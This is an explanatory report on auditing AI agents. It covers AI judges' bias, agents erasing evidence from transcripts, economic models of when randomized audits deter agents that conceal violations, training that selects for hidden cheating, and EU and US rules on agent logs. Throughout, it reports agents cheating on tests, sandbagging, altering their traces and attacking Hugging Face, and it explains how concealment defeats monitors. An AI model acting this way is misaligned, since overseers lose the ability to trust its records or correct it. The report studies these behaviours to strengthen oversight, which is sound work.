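Telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias. Similarly, METR found that telling auditors which model had produced a transcript made no difference to how well they detected sandbagging. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving the transcript to an auditor in a new conversation, instead of asking the agent at the end of a run whether it followed the rules. The company should also test its auditor under the same conditions as in actual use. Khullar and colleagues found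 that the bias was strongest when models judged work they had just produced, so a test on a fixed set of examples can miss it.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges assess models from their own family differently. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. The effect was too small to substantially change how the models compared. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found no such advantage. On transcripts, a Qwen judge scored 0.988 when the text came from a smaller Qwen model, while an unrelated DeepSeek judge scored 0.999.

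Neither result is strong evidence about whether an auditor would protect a related agent from the consequences of serious misconduct. To do that, the auditor would have to recognise that the agent was related to it, understand what was at stake and choose to mislead the person who asked. OpenAI's auditors did flag the cheating by OpenAI's o3, so an auditor can correctly judge an agent from the same developer, at least in an obvious case. Sol's sympathetic reading of the Hugging Face transcripts may have come from favouring OpenAI's models, or Sol may adopt the viewpoint of any agent it reads about. The investigators used only Sol for the analysis, so they could not compare its reading with that of another developer's model.

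A good test would have auditors from several developers read runs by agents from those same developers, then compare every verdict with human labels. MALT is poorly suited to testing auditors on sandbagging this way, because all 1,505 of its artificial sandbagging cases come from one Anthropic model. METR's Claude auditors also did rather poorly overall, which METR attributes to using one prompt for every model. Until someone runs a better test, an investigator can use auditors from two unrelated developers and read the cases where they disagree, though this would miss mistakes that both auditors make.

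### When the transcript itself is false

Every accuracy figure for these auditors depends on the transcripts being true. METR's human reviewers also worked from the transcripts. If an agent had erased evidence of its misconduct from a transcript, a reviewer could have labelled the run innocent, and an AI auditor that agreed would have counted as correct.

MALT's artificial sandbagging runs are altered records, because METR had a model rewrite parts of their reasoning. METR checked a hundred transcripts and found no mistakes in the editing, but it did not ask the auditors to look for signs of editing. The auditors' catch rates therefore measure how well they recognise misconduct in a transcript, not whether they would notice that someone had changed it.

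Erased evidence also makes estimates of how often agents misbehave too low. In the example of a million runs, suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 misbehaving agents clean up their transcripts so well that the runs look innocent. The auditor catches 98% of the other 8,000 and treats the 2,000 as it would innocent runs. The formula then gives a rate of 0.8% instead of 1%. Checking a sample of the flags by hand would not correct this, because the reviewers read the same transcripts.

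## When audits deter agents that can hide evidence: an economic model

Companies usually audit their agents to prevent violations as well as find them. An agent that expects an audit may follow the rules, but it may instead break them and try harder to hide the evidence. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to work out when each response is the better choice for the agent.

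The model starts from a rule that the economist Gary Becker proposed for crime in 1968: a sanction deters misconduct when the expected sanction exceeds the gain. Suppose that finishing a task by a forbidden route is worth 1 point to an agent, and that the developer catches one violation in ten. Any sanction above 10 points then deters the violation. If the sanction is above 100 points, catching one violation in a hundred is enough, so large sanctions can replace frequent inspections.

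Larger penalties deter people only up to a point. A person can't pay a fine larger than their wealth, and an employee who might lose everything through bad luck will ask for higher pay or refuse the job. Neither limit applies to an AI agent, because its developer writes the training objective and decides how many points to deduct for a detected violation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had already applied such models of deterrence to AI alignment. The developer still has to act on evidence that the agent can alter, and Gans and Holden concentrate on this limit.

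### How often a developer must audit

Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *S* the sanction and *a* the share of runs that the developer audits at random. The agent can put effort into concealment, which lowers *d*, the chance that an audit of a run with a violation finds it. A violation then costs the agent *a* × *d* × *S* on average. This is at least as large as the gain if

*a* ≥ *g* / (*d* × *S*)

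With a gain of 1, a detection probability of 0.5 and a sanction of 20, auditing 10% of runs is enough to deter the agent. The table shows how the required audit rate rises as concealment improves.

| Chance that an audit finds the violation | Audit rate needed, sanction of 20 | Audit rate needed, sanction of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 100% | 2% |
| 1% | Impossible (500%) | 10% |
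| 0% | Impossible | Impossible |

A larger sanction makes up for weak evidence but not for missing evidence, because if an audit never finds anything, the expected sanction is zero however large the nominal sanction is.

This formula simplifies the one in the paper, where the agent chooses how much to conceal and concealment reduces its gain. The developer then has to deter the combination of violation and concealment with the largest net gain per unit of remaining detection probability. The following example uses invented numbers, with a gain of 1 and a sanction of 20.

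| Concealment | Cost to the agent | Chance that an audit finds the violation | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 6.25% |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Heavy | 0.9 | 5% | 10% |

The developer has to audit 20% of runs, because moderate concealment is the hardest to deter. Heavy concealment hides more but uses up nearly all the gain. If the agent can also erase the evidence completely at a cost of 0.6, it keeps 0.4 whatever the developer does, so no audit rate or sanction deters it. If erasure cost 1.1, it would never be worth it. Access restrictions and tamper-evident logs can therefore work where sanctions can't, by making erasure impossible or unprofitable.

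### Why more audits can catch fewer violators

Gans and Holden define the catch rate as the probability of detecting an agent that still commits a violation. They prove that this rate can fall when the developer audits more. In the example above, an agent with a gain of 1 does best without concealment if the developer audits 1% of runs. An audit finds 80% of unconcealed violations, so the catch rate is 0.8%. If the developer audits 2% of runs, the agent does better with moderate concealment. An audit then finds only 20% of violations, and the catch rate drops to 0.4%.

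The extra audits still deter some violations. An agent that gains only 0.25 from a violation breaks the rules at a 1% audit rate but not at 2%. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 tasks with each of these two gains. Doubling the audit rate halves violations, from 200,000 to 100,000, but cuts detected violations from 1,600 to 400. A manager who looked only at detections would conclude that violations had fallen by three-quarters.

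This makes falling detections a dangerous measure of success. It also complicates AI auditors' estimates of misconduct, which assume that the auditor's catch rate stays the same, because a stricter audit policy may lower that rate. Gans and Holden cite a similar effect in a 2008 model of human crime by Eric Langlais, in which more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests even as crime increases. They add that an agent that continues to violate can do more harm to third parties when audits increase, because its concealment may itself be harmful.

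### What rare audits require

Rare random audits are attractive because they require few resources. Gans and Holden show that they can deter every type of agent in the model, including those that gain most from a violation, if evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn before acting whether the developer will audit its run, and the developer can make the sanction as large as necessary.

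Audits can deter an agent even if some of the evidence is lost. A 1% chance of detection is enough if the sanction is large enough, provided the agent cannot push that chance ever closer to zero while still making a profit.

Audit selection needs to be secret because an agent that knows which runs will be audited can confine its violations to the others. Suppose that finding out whether its run has been selected lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, and that an unaudited violation gains it 1. If the developer audits a fraction *a* of runs, the agent's average payoff from this strategy is (1 − *a*) − 0.3, so the developer has to audit at least 70% of runs to make it unprofitable. The size of the sanction makes no difference, because the agent never violates in an audited run. A policy of rare audits and severe sanctions is therefore the easiest for such an agent to exploit. The developer should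 randomly select runs for audit after the agent has acted, or store the selection where the agent cannot access it.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses a related idea in an earlier model, where a developer disciplines an agent that cannot tell a test from a real task. Keeping the agent from telling them apart may be hard, since current language models often recognise tests.

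The most obvious penalty, taking away the reward for the task, is often too small to deter violations. If the reward is 1 point and an audit finds half of all violations, an agent that would otherwise earn nothing still gains half a point on average by committing a violation, even if the developer audits every run. A workable sanction must leave an agent that is caught worse off than if it had never attempted the task.

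The developer can also choose at random among several evaluators, programs that score the agent's work in different ways. Suppose there are two, and honest work scores 0.6 with both, while an exploit scores 1.0 with one and 0.3 with the other. The exploit averages 0.65, so an agent that cares only about its average score will use it. But the developer could train the agent to dislike uncertain scores enough that it would prefer a certain 0.6.

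This fails if the exploit scores above 0.6 with both evaluators after subtracting the costs of concealment. Gans and Holden also find that a more cautious agent that still uses an exploit conceals it at least as thoroughly as a less cautious one. They advise the developer to look at the work itself rather than aim for equal scores, because two ways of working can score equally while one does much less of the real task.

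### Credit for stopping

Some tasks have no permitted solution. If stopping earns the agent nothing, the worst penalty is losing the task's reward, and making an unauthorised attempt doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff, then the attempt can't leave the agent worse off than stopping, and it is strictly better unless detection is certain.

Giving an agent credit for stopping reduces what it gains from a violation. Suppose a successful violation earns 1 point and the developer gives 0.8 points for correctly reporting that the task is impossible. Violating then gains the agent only 0.2 points more than stopping. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a sanction of 20 points, the audit rate needed to deter violations falls from 10% to 2%. Credit also helps where the agent can erase evidence. If erasing it is equivalent to losing 0.3 points, the violation leaves the agent worse off than stopping,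 even though no audit would find it.

It is harder to get an agent to stop and report once it has broken a rule. A low fine for agents that confess encourages disclosure but does less to deter the first violation, and a high fine does the reverse. Gans and Holden suggest a separate, larger sanction for continuing after a breach. Leniency for confession then works only if the agent can't easily continue without leaving evidence.

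### How the model fits the July incident

Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They trace the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer to the benchmark's published description, and point out that much of what the agents did because of this belief was concealment.

On this reading, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it, and the failures were in the size of the sanction and the timing of the audit draw, both of which OpenAI controlled. The penalty agents expected, disqualification, could take away no more than the credit for the task, and agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. Because the scorer was fixed in advance, agents had a reason to find out how it worked.

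The tasks fit the argument for giving agents credit when they stop. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI has since said that it will reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

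Gans and Holden's account of the incident is plausible, but they wrote it afterwards, and other explanations also fit. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. Training that rewards persistence could produce this habit even if no agent compared the value of an attempt with the value of stopping. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, so the sanction in OpenAI's actual objective may have mattered less than the one they imagined. The claim that the evidence survived is stronger for the days before July 13 than for the following week, for which the investigators had no transcripts.

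### When training favours concealment

In Gans and Holden's model, the agent understands the audit rules and picks the best response. Hochberg gets a similar result without assuming that foresight. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If a monitor detects open cheating more often than concealed cheating, penalising detected cheating leaves the concealed kind with more reward, and training can make it more common.

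In Hochberg's example, a completed task earns 1 point. Honest work reduces the payoff by 0.05, cheating reduces it by 0.01, and concealing the cheating reduces it by another 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. A penalised agent loses only its reward. These values are illustrative, not measured. They give the following average payoffs.

| Share of detected cheating that the developer penalises | Honest work on a solvable task | Open cheating | Concealed cheating |
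|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

With no penalties, open cheating gives the agent the highest payoff. Once the developer penalises more than 2.5% of detections, concealed cheating does better than open cheating, because the agent loses less by hiding evidence than it would from penalties. Honest work on solvable tasks beats concealed cheating only when the developer penalises more than 20% of detections. Between these thresholds, concealed cheating is the best strategy on every task, though at 10% its lead over honest work is only 0.01.

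A developer who audited one run in ten and only withheld the reward would be in this range. Rare audits therefore need the large sanctions in Gans and Holden's model. Without those sanctions, rare audits can make open cheating unprofitable but still not make honest work the best choice.

Even penalising every detection does not deter concealed cheating on impossible tasks, where it still earns 0.87 and honest work earns nothing. The agent may also be unsure which tasks are impossible. In the example, concealed cheating beats honest work whenever the agent thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that a task is impossible, so it can also cheat on solvable tasks that look difficult.

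A fine on top of the lost reward can make concealed cheating unprofitable. In the example, the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward, which matches the simple formula. Concealed cheating on an impossible task gains 0.97 after costs, and the monitor detects 10% of it, so the total sanction has to exceed 9.7 if the developer checks every run. The lost reward accounts for 1 of that, and the fine has to cover the remaining 8.7. If the developer checked only one run in ten, the total would have to exceed 97.

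If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the fine needed to deter cheating doubles to 17.4 times the reward, because honest agents sometimes pay it too. If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no fine is large enough. The developer also can't work out the right fine from the monitor's flags, because it can't tell from them how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

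Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating. A developer could, for example, make the test files read-only and score the agent's code on tests the agent has never seen. If cheating brings no reward even when nobody notices, the agent has no reason to hide it. But developers mostly fix the flaws their monitors find, so this approach may also miss the least visible forms of cheating.

When OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a run during training, the run keeps its reward and stays in the training data, because OpenAI worries that penalties would select for concealment. The sanctions in Gans and Holden's model would require penalizing flagged runs instead. The model supports doing so only where evidence survives concealment, and a developer often doesn't know in advance whether it will.

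### An audit that training never uses

After a developer introduces a penalty, a fall in flagged runs could mean agents have stopped cheating or have started hiding it. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with a second, independent monitor. The developer must not use the second monitor in training or to choose which version of a model to release, since either use would favour models that evade it.

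In the example, 30% of tasks are impossible, and the second monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating, compared with 10% for the training monitor. After the penalty, the share of runs flagged by the training monitor falls from 29% to 3%, which looks like a success, but the share flagged by the second monitor falls only from 30% to 18%. Dividing the 15-point gap between the two monitors' flag rates after the penalty by the 50-point difference in their detection rates gives the true share of runs with concealed cheating, 30%.

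An auditor can detect concealed cheating before it becomes more common than open cheating. Both monitors read the same random sample of runs, and the auditor looks only at the runs that exactly one of them flagged. If the second monitor flagged clearly more than half of these, concealed cheating is probably present. An audit of 200 runs has an 80% chance of detecting it 4.6 units of simulated training time after the penalty begins, and an audit of 500 runs has the same chance after 3.1 units. Concealed cheating overtakes open cheating on impossible tasks after 5.0 units. These units have no fixed equivalent in days.

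Once concealment has fully spread, an audit of about 50 runs is enough. If the second monitor detects only 30% of concealed cheating, the auditor needs about 180 runs. Both numbers are small by the standards of AI training, so the number of runs to read is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Finding a second monitor that is better at detecting concealment is harder. If agents that evade the first monitor also evade the second, their results will agree while the cheating continues. This could easily happen if both monitors read the same altered trace, so the second would do better to use a log from a separate program or the results of hidden tests. The comparison can also raise a false alarm if the two monitors flag innocent runs at different rates. The auditor therefore has to measure both monitors' error rates on runs where the correct answer is known.

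### Whether agents respond to sanctions as the models assume

Neither work includes a field test. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that Gans and Holden have not tried their proposed controls in a company's working network. Hochberg says that nobody has tested whether the payoff conditions apply to the training of language models. The usefulness of both works depends on whether real agents respond to rewards and sanctions roughly as the equations assume.

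A trained agent may have different preferences from those its developer wrote into the training objective. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats an agent's preferences and abilities as unknown, because both emerge from training rather than explicit design. If this is right, a 20-point sanction in the objective does not guarantee that the agent will treat a detected violation as 20 times worse than losing a reward of 1.

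Gans and Holden concede that, for an AI agent, "a nominal sanction need not change its ranking of actions". For example, if a developer's instructions tell an agent that it will lose 20 points for each violation, this need not change the agent's choices if training never gave it a reason to care about points. They also concede that hiding evidence need not use up any of the agent's own resources when it uses the developer's computers to do it. In that case, an agent that can erase the evidence will gain from even a small violation, so the developer has to block erasure and can't rely on it being too difficult to be worthwhile.

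The model also assumes that the agent correctly understands its chances of being audited. A trained agent may know only what it experienced in training, where severe but rare sanctions may hardly appear. With a 10% audit rate and a detection probability of 0.5, the developer penalises an average of one violation in twenty. An agent that broke a rule 20 times in training would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never being sanctioned. The average sanction would be large enough to deter an agent that knew the odds, but an agent that was never sanctioned would have learned that violations go unpunished. Developers could reduce the problem by auditing much more often in training than in ordinary use, though an agent that could tell the two apart might then behave well only in training.

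*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Training penalises only the violations that somebody notices, so agents learn to respond to the risk of a penalty, as drivers do near a speed camera, rather than to treat the act as wrong. Agents at work mostly act unobserved, can often tell when someone is watching, and can gain from violations in ways that training never included. The paper argues that penalties aren't enough for rules against fraud or breaches of confidence, and that violating these rules should be impossible.

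An agent that gains 1 point from a violation in training may gain the equivalent of 50 in a real task. A sanction of 20 would then be far too small at any audit rate. The objection is weaker for rules that a developer can enforce through access controls, such as a ban on editing the stored trace, because the agent's motives then matter less.

In Hochberg's simulations, even a simple learner can fail to find the response that earns the highest reward. In the equations, a sufficiently large reward for honest reports eventually displaces concealed cheating. But when Hochberg trained a small neural network that used the same weights for solvable and impossible tasks, concealed cheating still prevailed in 50 of 100 runs. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, it prevailed in all 50 runs. The network settled into concealed cheating before it had tried reporting often enough to learn that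 reporting earned more reward. When the reward for reports was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. Developers who want to give credit for stopping would therefore probably do better to introduce it early, before adding penalties.

Experiments with real language models have had mixed results. In one study that Hochberg summarises, researchers penalised models for responses that a lie detector flagged. The models learned to evade a less accurate detector and deceived in over 85% of responses, but they responded honestly when the detector was more accurate or when there were stronger limits on how far training could change them. This fits the prediction that the result depends on how much concealed misconduct the monitor can detect, although the researchers did not measure the costs in the equations.

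Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models were penalised according to a deception probe, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A low deception score was poor evidence of good work. Of the 119 runs that ended with one, 75 produced code that passed the visible test much more often than the full set of tests. When Hochberg ran the models' text through an unchanged copy of the original model and applied the same probe there, 67 runs had low scores, and 33 of those still had a large gap between the two pass rates.

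But the largest gaps, of more than 30 percentage points, became rarer as penalties increased. They occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the highest penalty. The runs don't test Hochberg's model, since they include no measure of the agents' beliefs or the cost of concealment, but they are a reason not to assume that penalties usually backfire.

Models also differ in how they respond to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, where unsupervised models tend to drift above competitive prices. They tried logging the decisions, asking the model to revise its price once, and blocking prices. Blocking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and a request for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under every form of oversight.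 These interventions differ from random audits with sanctions, but the results suggest that a developer can't assume one model's response to oversight will predict another's.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) contains the closest experiment to an audit policy. It reports that frequent audits reduce what economists call rent, a gain that an agent has not earned through useful work. Most of the models tested had one to two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and they operated in a computational sandbox. The experiment offers some support for frequent audits, but little evidence on whether rare audits with severe sanctions would deter a large agent.

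## What European and American law asks of agents' logs

In the cases so far, the companies decided for themselves what their agents logged. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will take part of that decision away from them. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

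### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, developers must decide what to log based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose. Two providers of similar agents could therefore log different things, and an auditor may find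 that the field needed to check a rule is missing.

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

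By contrast, a provider must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating an old decision could therefore receive a full description of how the system was supposed to keep logs, but not the logs themselves.

The duty to keep logs covers only those under the company's control. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may control very few of the logs. A third company may supply the language model and hold the only independent copy of the agent's exchanges with the model. Article 25 requires the provider and that supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement is a good place to secure a second copy of the record, but the Act does not require it to include one.

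A company can also have a retention policy without having the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Whether the log must be out of the agent's reach

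None of these articles expressly requires logs to be tamper-evident or stored where the system cannot change them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on robustness and cybersecurity, would be the obvious place for such a rule, but it doesn't mention logs. It requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. An agent that edits its own trace is not a third party, and the trace may not count as an output.

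Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within them. This requirement could cover an agent that deletes its log by mistake while freeing up disk space, but it is harder to apply to one that deletes the log deliberately and otherwise works as designed.

The duty to keep logs is probably a better legal basis for protecting them. The articles make no exception for logs that the system destroys, so a company whose agent erased a log after two months has not kept it for the required six months. A provider must also ensure a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it would struggle to argue that a log the agent can rewrite provides this. These arguments are untested because the articles do not apply yet.

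Even if courts accept an implied duty to protect logs from alteration, it is hard to enforce. With a reasoned request, authorities can demand the logs that a provider controls. But if the agent has altered an entry and nothing in the log reveals the change, the file will look complete, and both the authority and the provider may be unaware of the change. An express rule requiring tamper-evident logs, or copies outside the agent's reach, would give inspectors something to check before an incident.

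### Two standards that could fill the gap

Technical standards may supply the detail that the Act lacks. In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment, the first part of which covers logging. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft is meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but most have a strong reason to, because regulators presume that a system that follows one meets the corresponding legal requirements.

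VDE lists six subjects in the draft: how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, monitoring after sale, monitoring by deployers, the instructions for use, and remote biometric identification. Protection against tampering is not listed separately, though the part on implementation could include it.

The European draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. A shared information model would help auditors compare logs from different companies, but using a standard format does not make a log harder to alter.

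In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. If the final European standard requires storage that the system cannot write to, many providers will build such storage. If it doesn't, a provider could follow the standard with an editable log and have a good claim to comply with Article 12.

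### Why the duties start late

The logging articles do not apply yet, partly because work on standards has been slow. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed their start without changing their wording.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
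| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave two main reasons for changing the original dates. The standards, official guidance and national supervisory authorities were late, and the legislators feared that keeping the dates would raise companies' costs considerably without justification.

This reasoning is stronger for the duty to log events than for the duty to keep logs. A finished standard helps a provider decide which events to log, but an employer can keep existing logs for six months without one, so the legislators could have let that duty start on time. One argument for the delay is that a duty no authority supervises may achieve little. Still, a legal duty to keep logs would make a company more likely to have the relevant one if a customer sued.

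The transition rules also exempt high-risk systems that reach the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model under this exemption. A provider that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties indefinitely, unless it intends the agent for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030.

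Agents change often, which may limit the exemption. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, few agents will stay exempt for long. Otherwise, an agent could become much better at altering its trace without coming under the logging rules.

The Commission can also limit the logging duties for systems built into products where other product law gives equivalent protection. Machinery is now covered separately, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

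### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose that in January 2028 the bicycle company receives 300 applications for jobs as tour guides. It uses an agent, newly on the market, that reads each application, scores it from 1 to 10 and rejects it if the score is below 5. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks, but this agent isn't exempt because it profiles people.

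The software firm that sells the agent has to build logging into it and explain in the instructions how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The bicycle company has to follow those instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor how the agent works, and tell applicants that the company is using a high-risk system. Each company keeps the logs it controls.

On 10 January, the agent rejects an applicant, who complains of discrimination in September. If the company kept its logs for only six months, it deleted the entry in July. Whether this broke the law depends on whether six months was an appropriate period for a recruitment system. In France, where applicants have five years to bring a discrimination claim, it is easy to argue that six months was too short. But data-protection law gives the company a reason to delete entries sooner, because the log describes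 300 people, most of whom will never complain. The company could keep the entries and destroy the encryption keys for personal details it no longer needs, but it would first have to decide which details might matter in a later claim.

The log may also record too little. Suppose it shows the application, the score of 4 and the time of the rejection. The company says that a manager reviewed every rejection, but the log has no field for this. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result in face recognition, but not in recruitment, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether the review took place.

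*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this kind of omission makes ordinary logs insufficient under the Act for high-risk work that people and AI share. Such logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, what a person delegated, or whether anyone exercised oversight. This is an ambitious reading of Article 12, which refers only to events relevant to its three purposes. It is still sound advice for the bicycle company, which could support its claim by adding a few fields to each review.

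### A general coding agent

Suppose the same company also uses a coding agent to maintain its booking website. The Act classifies systems by the harm their use could do to people, not by their ability to interfere with evidence. Writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the logging articles do not apply to this agent, even though an agent with a command line may be able to change its trace much more easily than one that can only read and score applications.

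| | Agent that screens applicants | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Yes | No, unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose |
| Must it be able to log automatically? | Yes | No |
| Who must keep its logs? | Provider and deployer, for at least six months, where they control them | Nobody, under these articles |
| Must its logs be tamper-evident? | Not expressly | No |

But if the bicycle company instructs the coding agent to read and rank the 300 applications, it turns a general tool into a high-risk recruitment system. Under Article 25, the company then becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties, including the logging required by Article 12. The agent's original developer normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

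The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, stronger powers over agents whose developer also makes the underlying model. The AI Office can order the developer to give it access to the system and to retain any data needed to check compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors. These powers would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who had to negotiate for their data. But the AI Office can use them only to enforce the Act, which doesn't require a general coding agent to keep a trace. An order to retain data also can't recover entries that the agent has already erased.

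The logging rules would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident even if they had been in force. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. The agents also weren't being used for any of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk. Some of the best evidence so far of agents trying to falsify their records therefore comes from an activity that the logging articles probably don't cover.

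### A disputed purchase in the United States

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill from July 2026, would create duties only if it became law. A disputed purchase is a useful test of this or any other law on agents' records, because an audit of the purchase can fail even when every company has kept an accurate log.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a bicycle helmet for no more than $80. The customer later finds a $140 charge and disputes it. Three companies hold records.

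| Company | What its record shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | An order for a $140 helmet, placed through the customer's account and delivered | Who or what placed the order, and on what instruction |
| Agent provider | The customer's instruction, the $80 limit, and a completed call to a checkout tool | The order number, the final price or the charge |
| Payment service | A $140 charge to the customer's stored card | The item, the agent's run or the limit |

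All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction, which breaks what *Auditable Agents* calls the chain of responsibility. The customer may have used the agent for several purchases that day, or bought the more expensive helmet in person. Matching the records by time may suggest an answer, but it is guesswork when several orders fall close together.

The companies need a shared identifier to link their records. Longer storage or hash chains would not help, because the link was never recorded. The agent provider could create the identifier when the customer gives the instruction, and attach it to the order and the payment. The customer's own device could sign the $80 limit, so that the agent could not raise it unnoticed. An auditor could then follow the identifier through all three records, and to hide the overspending, an agent would have to alter records at three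 companies.

A law could require this by specifying the linking fields, who creates them and who must pass them on. Requiring each company to keep its own logs would not close the gap. The EU's logging articles would not close it either, because they apply to high-risk uses and ordinary shopping is not one.

Until the records are linked, the outcome of a dispute may depend on who has to prove what. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally requires a bank to show that the customer authorised a transfer from their account. The rules make an exception where the customer gave a card or password to the person who made the payment, but it is unclear whether this applies to an AI agent, because an agent is not a person. If it doesn't, banks will have a strong interest in having a record of the customer's instruction.

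American law already regulates the integrity of records in some sectors. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers that store required records electronically to either use a format that can't be overwritten or erased, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The rule covers particular business records, not agents' traces in general. But it shows that legislators and regulators can require protection against tampering without prescribing a technology, and the AI Act could have included a similar choice.

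Elsewhere, companies may face consequences only in court. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act against a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit, if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and cannot replace it. The most severe measures, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, require that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. A company whose agent erased a trace could deny that intent. The dispute would then be about whether it was reasonable to leave the trace where the agent could erase it. Doing so becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates that agents can alter their records.

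### Who may see the records

The AI Act gives authorities access to logs on request, but its logging articles give no such right to a rejected applicant or an outside researcher. Article 86 separately entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. However, the deployer provides that explanation, and an applicant has little means of checking it without the log.

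In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society proposed access to incident records and independent review. A legal right to such access would address the main complaint about the Hugging Face investigation, that OpenAI set its terms. Reviewers with that right could have asked for the transcripts from July 13 to 19 without depending on OpenAI's goodwill.

Companies have reasonable objections to opening their traces widely, because a trace can contain customers' personal data, trade secrets and working instructions for an attack. Limiting access to vetted reviewers with a duty of confidentiality would meet most of these concerns, but the company should not choose the reviewers or decide what they may publish.

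Besides granting a right of access, the law would need to make companies preserve records from the moment they learn of an incident. That duty would not have saved the agents' first message board, which OpenAI wiped by accident before it knew of the incident. Only a routine copy kept outside the agents' reach would have preserved it.
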